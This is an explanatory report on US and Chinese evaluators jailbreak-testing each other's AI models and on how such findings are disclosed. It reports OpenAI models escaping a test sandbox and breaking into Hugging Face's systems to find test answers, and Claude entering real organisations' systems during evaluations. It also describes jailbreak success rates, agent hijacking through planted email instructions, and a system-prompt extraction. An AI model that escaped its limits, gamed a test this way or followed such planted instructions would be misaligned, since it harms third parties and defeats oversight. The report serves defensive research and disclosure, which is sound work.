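# Public testing of rival AI models between the United States and China as a form of incident disclosure

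## What public testing of a rival's model is, and what disclosure requires

In public testing of a rival's AI model, a government body or security firm in one country runs a model from another, looks for ways to make it fail, and publishes what it finds. American and British institutes and companies repeatedly did this with Chinese models in 2025 and 2026, and Chinese institutes and agencies published findings about American models and tools. Until September 2026, when the United States and China announced a line for warnings about serious AI incidents, the two governments had no agreed way to pass such findings to each other, and publication partly served that purpose.

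Much of the published material consists of test findings, which are failures that an evaluator provoked. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, produced a well-known example in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to get around refusals. The testers sent those requests themselves, and nobody was harmed.

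An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, outside a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed one on 21 July 2026. Several of its models escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internet during an internal test of their hacking ability. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

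The Hugging Face case began in a test, but it counts as an incident because the harm fell on a real company outside the test and nobody at OpenAI had set out to produce it. The difference between an incident and a test finding also affects who needs to be told. After an incident, the people harmed come first. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and had reached two of them when it published on 30 July. A test finding has no victim yet, and it is most useful to the model's developer.

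NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. In the slides, incident reporting means a formal notification to a designated government authority, while information sharing means a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A public test of a foreign model is closer to information sharing, although a government can publish its results without expecting a reply.

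### Who can test whose model

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run, test or alter it without the developer's consent. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

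That is why a foreign government can test them without asking. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, a later model than those in the 2025 test, it ran the weights on rented cloud processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published benchmark results to rule out errors in its set-up. None of this required an account with DeepSeek. The developer also has no way to monitor such a test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists this inability to monitor use among the main risks of releasing weights. An evaluator who holds the weights can also retrain the model on harmful material to see the worst that a skilled attacker could get out of it.

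Defenders benefit from the same freedom. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's models, it first tried hosted American models, but their safeguards blocked the real attack code it needed to analyse. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

Chinese evaluators do not have the same access to the leading American models, which are closed and not offered in China by their developers. Anthropic has the strictest policy. It forbids the use of Claude in China and also refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies registered elsewhere, Free Press Journal reported in July 2026. OpenAI and Google do sell to some of those companies, including the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both developers confirmed these sales, which are legal, according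 to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*.

Brokers also resell access to Claude accounts on a grey market, as IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes. Relay servers pool accounts and pass on users' requests, so the American company sees only the relay. Markovic (2026) reported for the news site Help Net Security that the security firm Team Cymru had counted more than 80,000 such relays.

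All of these routes are poor substitutes for downloading the model. A paying customer can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect or retrain the model, and the developer can see the requests, update the model partway through a test or close the account. Anyone using a relay must also trust its operator to pass each request, unaltered, to the model it advertises. A Chinese institute that published results obtained this way would in effect be admitting that it had breached the developer's terms. Chinese tests of the leading American models are therefore likely to go less deep, however skilled the testers are. This does not apply to the smaller set of American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which a Chinese institute can download as freely as CAISI downloads DeepSeek's.

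### What the tests measure

Most of the tests concern two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and agent hijacking. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request to write a phishing email. In agent hijacking, someone other than the user attacks an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. CAISI defines hijacking as planting malicious instructions in data that an agent may read. For example, an agent summarizing the day's emails might find an instruction in one of them to send the user's passwords to a stranger, and follow it.

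Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack got the model to do something it should have refused. If 30 attempts out of 200 succeed, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on the attack, the set of requests and the rule for what counts as success, so rates from different reports are rarely directly comparable. A low rate can also mislead, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 5%, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

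An attacker faces safeguards at two levels. Model-level safeguards are the refusals that a developer trains into the weights. System-level safeguards are the filters and monitoring that the developer runs around the model. The Claude models in Anthropic's three incidents, for example, had their safety training but ran without the automatic filters and monitoring that protect the public service. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, similarly distinguishes a model, the trained artefact, from a system, the product that someone builds around it.

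A downloaded copy comes with only model-level safeguards. UK AISI (the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body) observes that these are not easily separated from the model, so they cannot be switched off like a filter. But further training can remove them, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples was enough.

Whether a model is tested from its weights or through its developer's service matters for any comparison between countries. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from local weights and not through DeepSeek's own service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes, so the results don't reflect any filters DeepSeek runs on that service. A test of a closed model through its developer's service measures training and filters together. Comparing the two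 results is fair for a business choosing between a download and a subscription, but less fair as a judgement of how well each developer trained its model.

### How coordinated disclosure works, and where it breaks down

Computer security has a settled procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product reports it privately to the maker. The maker acknowledges and checks the report, then prepares a fix while the researcher keeps the flaw private for an agreed period, usually a few months. Once the fix is out, the researcher or a coordinating body publishes the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has brokered such exchanges since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that under the center's procedure no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

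In March and April 2025 the centre also notified seven AI companies, including DeepSeek, of two jailbreaks that worked on several of their services. It published a notice about them, CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), on 25 April. The notice says that various companies had changed their services, but the only company statement it reproduces is DeepSeek's, dated three weeks after the notification.

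The procedure works well for a hosted service because the developer controls every copy in use and can fix flaws without customers installing anything. CAISI reported two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that performs tasks on a user's behalf, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

Nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded, and an improved version helps only where users adopt it. The same is true of ordinary software, but coordinated disclosure still works there because the owner of a flawed program is its likely victim and has good reason to install the patch. With a model that is open to jailbreaks, the owner may be the attacker and have good reason to keep the old version. Agent hijacking looks more like an ordinary software flaw because it harms the person running the agent, so a private warning followed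 by a better release can do some good.

When a tester jailbreaks an open-weight model, it seems most sensible to publish the result early, to warn the businesses that rely on the model, and to give the technique to the affected developers in private. Withholding the technique does little against skilled users, who can remove the refusals altogether once they have the weights, but Tse and colleagues observe that ordinary users do not modify weights and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Jailbreaks also carry over from one model to another, as the two in the CERT notice did between DeepSeek and its American competitors, so a technique published to expose a Chinese model may work on an American one.

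A developer can also hold the private stage before release, when it can still withhold the model. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

Disclosure requires the developer to have a channel for receiving reports, and often it does not. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. American developers also fall short. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, mostly under agreements that forbid researchers to publish even after a fix. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a jailbreak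 that had drawn out instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google holds that such reports are the wrong tool because jailbreaks take long and varied work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

### Four questions to ask of a published finding

The cases from 2025 and 2026 differ a great deal in how close they came to coordinated disclosure. Four questions help to place them.

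- **Did the developer hear of the finding before the public did?** For a hosted service, early notice can close the hole before anyone exploits it. For an open-weight model it mainly gives the developer time to check the claim, repair its own hosted version and prepare its next release.
- **Could the developer reproduce it?** That takes the exact version of the model, the settings, the inputs and the rule for scoring answers. A bare percentage may be enough to warn customers, but it gives engineers very little to work on. The inputs that engineers need are also the ones an attacker would want, which is a reason for sending them privately.
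- **Did the developer answer, or change anything?** Silence is weak evidence of indifference when American companies also leave reports unanswered. An improvement in the next model is weak evidence too, unless something ties it to the report, because developers retrain their models for many reasons.
- **Did the testers provoke the failure, or did it occur in use?** A provoked failure shows that something can happen and leaves open how often it does. Evidence from use is especially scarce for open-weight models. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own records, and nobody holds such records for the many copies of a model that strangers have downloaded. A lack of reported incidents therefore says little about whether such a model is safe, just as a high attack success rate says little about how many people it has harmed.

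## Security firms' jailbreak tests of DeepSeek and Qwen in early 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Within days DeepSeek's app was the most popular download in the United States, and security firms had begun to publish R1's failures. KELA, a threat intelligence firm, was among the first. It got R1 to help with ransomware, toxins and explosives, and called the model "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT, according to *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* (Meyer, 2025). By 4 February Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, Enkrypt AI, Adversa AI and the research institute FAR.AI had all published their own tests. Developers have since replaced every model involved, so the figures describe only early 2025.

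### The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania test

AI security researchers at the network equipment company Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania, published a jailbreak test of DeepSeek's R1 on 31 January. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark that covers areas such as cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. R1 answered all 50. OpenAI's o1-preview, also a reasoning model, answered 26% (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, Fortune). The assessment cost less than $50.

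The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers and makes results easier to repeat. Software flagged refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The human check is important because an answer without a refusal can still be harmless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran one kind of attack against three open-weight models and scored the answers in several ways. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the cases as successful attacks, while a second AI model, which judged whether an answer was specific and convincing, counted 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's answers and found that 31 of 50 just repeated the request in English.

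Cisco's 100% is the share of requests for which the program found at least one working jailbreak, not the share of attempts that succeeded. A model that refused a request many times before complying once was scored the same as one that complied immediately. Some press coverage omitted this distinction. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, for example, reported that every jailbreak attempt against R1 had worked, which Cisco had not claimed.

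The team's technical paper, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 4 February 2025), describes a standard setting of 240 attempts per request, which gives a sense of how many attempts a test could involve. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one would work about 91% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model can refuse almost every attempt and still have an attack success rate close to 100%.

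The paper also has results for a single attempt per request, though not for R1. The ranges in the last column cover three versions of the attack.

| Model | Weights | Requests answered, many attempts | Requests answered, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 100% | not given |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | open | 96% | 34–56% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | closed | 86% | 28–42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | closed | 64% | 12–18% |
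| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | closed | 36% | 2–4% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | closed | 26% (Cisco's post) or 56% (paper) | 10–14% |

Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, did nearly as badly as R1 when the program could keep trying. When the program had only one attempt, Llama resisted at least about half of the requests. The published results are not enough to tell whether R1 did much worse than Llama with one attempt or about the same.

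Sabbaghi and colleagues' attack succeeded against o1-preview on between 6% and 56% of requests, depending on which other models they had used to prepare it, so the 26% figure (13 of 50 requests) may come from a weaker version. The version that succeeded on 100% of requests against R1 succeeded on 56% (28 of 50) against o1-preview, so 56% is the fairer comparison. By that figure, o1-preview did better than R1 on 22 of the 50 requests rather than 37.

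### What 50 out of 50 can show

The attack worked on all 50 requests, but a sample that small only supports a true success rate of at least about 94%, at 95% confidence. If the attack works on a share *p* of all such requests, the chance that it works on all 50 is *p*^50, which falls to 5% when *p* = 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.942.

That bound applies only to HarmBench requests like those the team sampled and to this attack with its many attempts, not to weaker attackers. It also does not measure how R1 behaves for users who mean no harm, which CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* later examined for programming.

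The small samples also make the ranking less reliable. Llama 3.1 refused two requests and R1 refused none. If the two models were equally weak, both refusals would come from Llama about one time in four, so the test gives no good reason to rank R1 below Llama. GPT-4o refused seven requests. If it were as weak as R1, all seven refusals would come from GPT-4o less than one time in a hundred, so that gap is probably real. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance, even at 56%.

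Cisco's tests did not establish why R1 failed so often. The team compared finished models without varying how they were trained, and Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, failed almost as often as R1. Cisco nonetheless suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and training the model to reason step by step, may have compromised R1's safety.

Other measurements disagree on whether reasoning makes a model easier to jailbreak. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 34.94% for R1 across 35 kinds of probe, slightly better than the 39.14% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), switching on extended reasoning in an otherwise identical model cut the attack success rate from 97% to 42%. DeepSeek's own later figures favour Cisco's suggestion. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 85.9%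 unsafe answers under jailbreaks for R1 and 36.4% for V3, DeepSeek's model without reasoning. Reasoning seems to help some models resist jailbreaks and make others more vulnerable, and Cisco's test could not show which effect it had on R1.

### KELA, Enkrypt AI and Adversa AI

KELA next tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both text and images. Alibaba had announced the model on 27 January, and KELA published *Alibaba’s Qwen 2.5-VL Model is Also Vulnerable to Prompt Attacks* (2025) three days later. KELA's testers got the model to explain how to write fraudulent emails, make an incendiary weapon, build password-stealing malware and carry out a ransomware attack. They put the ransomware request inside an image. One of the testers' techniques had been widely used against ChatGPT in 2023.

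KELA's post shows that the failures were possible, but it gives one demonstration of each and no count of attempts, so it has no rate to compare with Cisco's. The technique that worked was old and public, so Alibaba's engineers could have tested for it before release. KELA had made the same complaint about R1, which was vulnerable to jailbreaks that OpenAI had already fixed in ChatGPT. It added that the gaps in R1's refusals are easier to find because R1 shows users its reasoning, which OpenAI hid in o1-preview.

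Enkrypt AI, a Boston firm, got R1 to produce harmful content in 45% of its tests and insecure or malicious code in 78%, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*. The firm put R1's rate of harmful output at 11 times that of o1, which would make o1's about 4%. Neither that article nor the online summary of Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) gives the number of prompts, which is needed to calculate a margin of error. The ratio is especially sensitive to small changes because o1's rate is so low. If there were 100 prompts, for instance, o1 would have failed on about four, and two more failures would have lowered the ratio to about seven.

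Adversa AI's *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025) directly compares models from the two countries, testing seven models against four attacks, each with a single forbidden question. In the results table, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood all four attacks. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max withstood one, and DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi 1.5 withstood none. Google's Gemini Flash 2 Thinking Experimental also withstood none, though Adversa AI noted that Google had not yet put it into its public app.

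In total, 11 of 12 attacks on the Chinese models succeeded, compared with 4 of 16 on the American ones, and all four of those were on a single model. The gap is wide, but the results for individual models are weak evidence. Even if the four attacks were a random sample, which they were not, zero successes in four would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 53%, by the same calculation as before. The article's text also contradicts its table on one attack, reporting two vulnerable models, both Chinese, where the table marks four. Adversa AI itself said the comparison was not an exhaustive ranking.

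R1's attack success rate was 100% in Cisco's test, 45% in Enkrypt AI's, four out of four in Adversa AI's, and about 35% in *Weakest Link in the Chain*. These results do not contradict one another, because the requests, attacks and scoring rules all differed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and each measures it accurately.

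The number of attempts alone can break the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older Llama model, 50 times each and without any jailbreak, at a setting that makes answers unusually varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The second condition can fail even when two testers use the same scoring software. In a worked example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and an automated judge is right about each model 80% of the time. Because the judge overcounts harmful answers from one model and undercounts them from the other, it scores them at 60% and 46%.

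Cisco's comparison comes closest to meeting the conditions because its team used the same benchmark and kind of attack throughout and had people check the jailbreaks. Its main weakness is the unexplained figure for o1-preview. Comparing one firm's percentage for R1 with another firm's percentage for an American model meets neither condition.

### What the firms sell

All four firms sell AI security products, so each gains if customers conclude that a model is unsafe as its developer supplies it. Cisco described its method as similar to the one in its own product, AI Defense, and urged businesses to add third-party safeguards to their models. KELA ended its post on Qwen by promoting AiFort, its platform for testing AI systems. Enkrypt AI named its own testing tool in its report, and Adversa AI invited readers to book a demonstration.

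This gives the firms a reason to find fault with any model, not just Chinese ones. Cisco included Llama's 96% attack success rate in its comparison, and it later tested American models much more extensively. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested 15 closed American models with 2,006 single prompts each and found attack success rates from about 2% to 65%. When the attacker could adapt over a conversation, the rates ranged from about 8% to 88%.

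Commercial interest probably has more effect on what a firm emphasises. Enkrypt AI's list of key findings compares R1 with Claude 3 Opus on bias, GPT-4o on toxic language and o1 on insecure code. In the list, Enkrypt AI describes R1 as three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus, but further down it reports that R1 was about as biased as two other leading American models, GPT-4o and o1. A reader who saw only the list would think the Chinese model was unusually biased.

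### DeepSeek, open weights or the whole industry

DeepSeek's Chinese origin was an issue in Washington before Cisco published its test results. By 29 January, Meyer reported, the US Navy had told its members to avoid DeepSeek because of "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage", and the White House had said that the National Security Council was looking into it. This made the test results easy to read as a judgement on Chinese AI. The main objection to this reading is that open-weight models in general, or the whole industry, shared the weakness, and that it had little to do with China.

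On 3 February, FAR.AI published the best evidence for the objection. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) retrained four models on harmful examples. One was a smaller version of R1 that DeepSeek had built on Meta's Llama. The others were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, closed models that their developers let customers retrain online. Before retraining, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness, a measure of how specific and convincing their answers were. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. FAR.AI, a non-profit, had less to gain commercially than the security firms. It paid for the project from its own unrestricted funds, according to *Jailbreak-Tuning*, the full paper that Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published in July.

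The attack removed refusals from American and Chinese models equally easily, and keeping the weights closed did not prevent it. Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped this attack on the three closed models, but the models' developers had not applied one.

The firms had tested jailbreaks, however, which take less effort than retraining a model. The FAR.AI team also tried about a dozen jailbreaks on the same four models and on the full R1. The models did differ in these tests. R1 seemed "somewhat less robust" than the others, especially on non-violent crimes such as fraud, though the differences varied a lot between jailbreaks.

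Cisco's tests also suggest that R1's weakness was not peculiar to Chinese models, since attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Llama. The 86% success rate against GPT-4o shows that closed weights gave little protection against a persistent attacker. Palo Alto Networks found R1 vulnerable to three known techniques, one of which had worked 65% of the time on average against eight models the previous autumn, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks*. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* quotes Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief executive, arguing that every model can be broken with enough effort.

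But the models differed in how much effort an attack took, and safeguards are meant to raise that effort. Even by the paper's count, attacks failed on 22 of the 50 requests to o1-preview and 32 of the 50 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some developers had already done better than R1 by early 2025, so this part of the criticism of DeepSeek still holds despite the objection.

Open weights account for some of the difference, since the team tested Llama without Llama Guard, the separate filter that Meta offers with it. But a product built on open weights can still resist attacks. Sabbaghi and colleagues also attacked Cygnet, a hardened variant of a Llama model with a strict safety filter, and succeeded on one request in 50. Private weights did not protect Qwen 2.5 Max and Kimi 1.5, which were available only through their developers' services when Adversa AI jailbroke them.

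Which country's models fail more often also changes with the test. In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, the two Llama-based models failed more often (54% and 59%) than those from DeepSeek (35% and 39%) and Alibaba (both 39%). A developer's work on safeguards seems to explain more than its location. Adversa AI's results are consistent with a narrower claim, that Chinese developers rushed out their new reasoning models that winter with less safety work than OpenAI or Anthropic, but its test covered only three models and four attacks, too few to establish this.

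### DeepSeek's response

DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Fortune asked for comment on the Cisco results, Dyos reported on 2 February. Cisco's post does not mention notifying DeepSeek before publication, and KELA's does not mention notifying Alibaba. DeepSeek's engineers could still have repeated much of Cisco's test, because HarmBench is public and Sabbaghi and colleagues released their code. KELA's demonstrations gave Alibaba much less to measure an improvement against.

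Despite its silence, DeepSeek acted on some security researchers' reports in the same period. It closed an exposed database after the cloud security firm Wiz alerted it, and it fixed a leak of its chatbot's hidden instructions after another private report. Both flaws were in the service that DeepSeek ran itself, whereas the weak refusals were in weights that people had already downloaded.

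## Flaws reported privately to DeepSeek

In January 2025, while DeepSeek's app was climbing the download charts, the New York security firm Wiz checked the security of DeepSeek's servers. Its researchers mapped about 30 public DeepSeek web addresses and found within minutes that two of them led to a database with no password. Anyone could read everything in the database and take full control of it.

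The database held more than a million lines of logs, the earliest from 6 January. They contained users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz's researchers looked through the contents but did not run any commands more intrusive than that. They thought an attacker might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server.

Wiz then had trouble finding a contact at DeepSeek, so it sent its warning to every company email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. Nobody replied, but the article says DeepSeek closed the hole within half an hour. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, said it took "less than an hour" in Al Arabiya's *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web* (2025), while CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet*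 says "within hours". Wiz published its findings on 29 January, after the fix.

Closing the database could not protect chats that someone had already copied. Luttwak suspected that others had found the database before Wiz did, because it was so easy to find. *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), an automated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classifies the exposure as a direct harm to users' privacy. DeepSeek's model played no part in that harm, which came from unprotected logs, a failure that can happen at any online service.

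### Leaks through the chatbot

Wallarm, a firm that sells security for online services, reported a flaw in DeepSeek's chatbot. Its researchers used a jailbreak to get the chatbot to reveal what they believed was its full system prompt, the standing instructions that developers usually put at the start of each conversation, where the user does not see them. Wallarm says it informed DeepSeek and that DeepSeek has since fixed the flaw. The firm withheld its method but published the prompt, which is mostly general advice to be helpful, accurate and neutral.

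There is less evidence for this fix than for the one Wiz prompted. Wallarm does not say how it checked the fix, how long DeepSeek took or whether other jailbreaks still worked. SC Media's *New DeepSeek jailbreak discovered as attacks analyzed* also relies on Wallarm's statements.

DeepSeek had dealt with a similar report in late 2024. The security researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red found that if a user uploaded a malicious document to DeepSeek's chatbot, an attacker could take over that user's account. He could not find an address for security reports, so he used the app's general contact form. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* records a short exchange of messages and a fix one day later.

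That attack depended on two weaknesses. The model followed instructions hidden in a document, as in agent hijacking, and the web page handled the model's output unsafely. The researcher knew of no fix for the model's behaviour, in DeepSeek's product or anyone else's. But the web page had an ordinary software bug, and fixing it was enough to protect the account.

### Two jailbreaks and seven companies

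The most formal private warning to DeepSeek came from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) and concerned the two jailbreaks that also worked on American and European products. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsors CERT/CC, which is part of Carnegie Mellon University. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC may share a flaw with its sponsors before publication, so a foreign company that uses this route has to accept that the US government may hear of its flaws early. A researcher in China could hardly use CERT/CC to warn an American developer, because Chinese rules forbid passing unpublished flaws to anyone abroad except the product's maker, according to *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (Schneier, 2021).

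CERT/CC notified DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which it lists as the company behind the Grok chatbot, on 8 April. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists, though it can adjust the date. It published the note, VU#667211, on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond and X 17 days.

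DeepSeek replied on 27 March, thanking the centre for its report. It said the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example it had received were hallucinations, so no real information had leaked. It called the matter "a traditional jailbreak attack", not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protection. It did not claim to have blocked either jailbreak. The system prompt that Wallarm published may also have been hallucinated, since Wallarm does not say how it confirmed that the text was genuine.

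According to the note, CERT/CC had received no statement from any of the other six companies. But the note does not reliably show which products were vulnerable or which companies fixed them.

The note's text lists DeepSeek among the companies that both jailbreaks affected, but the vendor table below it marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak and "Unknown" for the second. The most likely explanation is that the two parts express the views of different organisations. CERT/CC wrote the text, but under the procedure in its *Case Handling*, each company selects its own status and CERT/CC staff approve it. CERT/CC's policy is to publish a company's view even when CERT/CC disagrees with it. DeepSeek probably chose "Not Affected" because it did not count a jailbreak that leaked nothing as a vulnerability. Its statement does not deny that the jailbreak worked.

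CERT/CC's current guidance, *For Vendors*, would not support that choice because it reserves "Not Affected" for products to which the flaw never applied. If a company defines vulnerabilities differently, the guidance suggests "Unknown" with a link to the company's position. CERT/CC staff can also add a comment to explain a disagreement, but this note has none.

The contradiction is worse in the machine-readable version of the note, which allows only two statuses, affected and not affected. The file CERT/CC published therefore lists a status only for DeepSeek, "not affected". A program that read only the status fields would find no affected companies, although the first jailbreak worked on products from eight. The eighth, Microsoft, is missing from the vendor table even though the text names its Copilot, so the note does not show whether CERT/CC contacted Microsoft.

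Some of the six companies with no published statement may still have acted. The note's text mentions statements from "various affected vendors", so some may have answered the centre without filing anything for publication. CERT/CC does not name the companies that changed their services, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks, or whether DeepSeek did.

DeepSeek did not respond, however, to another jailbreak report. The security firm Cato Networks contacted DeepSeek, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google about a technique that had produced working malware, according to SecurityWeek's *New Jailbreak Technique Uses Fictional World to Manipulate AI*. The three American companies confirmed receipt, though Google declined to look at the malicious code. DeepSeek may find a request from an established coordinator easier to recognise than one from an unfamiliar firm, but two cases are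 too few to tell.

### Which flaws the route suits

DeepSeek's distinction between a leak and a jailbreak is common in the industry. Piao and colleagues found that all nine AI company disclosure policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, while only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. Most of DeepSeek's American competitors would probably have classified the report as DeepSeek did in its answer to CERT/CC.

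Part of the reason is technical. The database Wiz found was under one company's control, a single change closed it, and anyone could check the fix by trying to connect. A jailbreak fix is much harder to confirm because a jailbreak may work only some of the time. If a tester retries a jailbreak ten times after a reported fix and it fails every time, the tester can rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence and assuming the attempts are independent. The test also doesn't show whether a reworded version of the same attack would work.

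For hosted models, though, this is a reason to adapt the procedure, not abandon it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber-related jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and send the same jailbreak to other developers. The British government's cyber security agency and UK AISI also see promise in programmes that reward people for reporting ways around AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. DeepSeek could run such a programme for its own app.

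Such a programme would help much less with flaws in R1's released weights, which DeepSeek cannot recall. Changing DeepSeek's system prompt does not affect downloaded copies, because whoever runs a copy writes their own system prompt. DeepSeek could train and publish a better model, but the 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows before disclosing a flaw publicly is a short time for that.

The catalogues that support software disclosure also fit models badly, because they identify a flaw by product and version. An entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025), lists "DeepSeek R1 through V3.1" as vulnerable. The fault is in a web page on one of DeepSeek's domains, and some outsiders told MITRE that the page was meant to work that way. A business running its own copy of R1 could see the entry and waste time looking for a bug that its copy does not contain.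 The entry does not cover R1's readiness to answer harmful requests, which every copy shares.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has argued that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partially and can make the system perform worse. It recommends that disclosures focus on ways to limit the damage. For an open-weight model, that means telling businesses that run copies of it what filters to add and what uses to avoid. CERT/CC's vendor table listed seven companies that develop models, but no businesses that only host DeepSeek's models or build on them.

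FLARE-AI, a reporting tool released in July 2026, could narrow that gap. It lets anyone file a standard report of an AI flaw and send it to developers, government agencies, the sites that host models, or CERT/CC. CERT/CC can then look for the same weakness in other products and alert companies that have built the model into theirs, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But it can privately warn only the companies it knows about, not the unknown users of a model like R1, so flaws in released weights still require some form of publication.

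## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025

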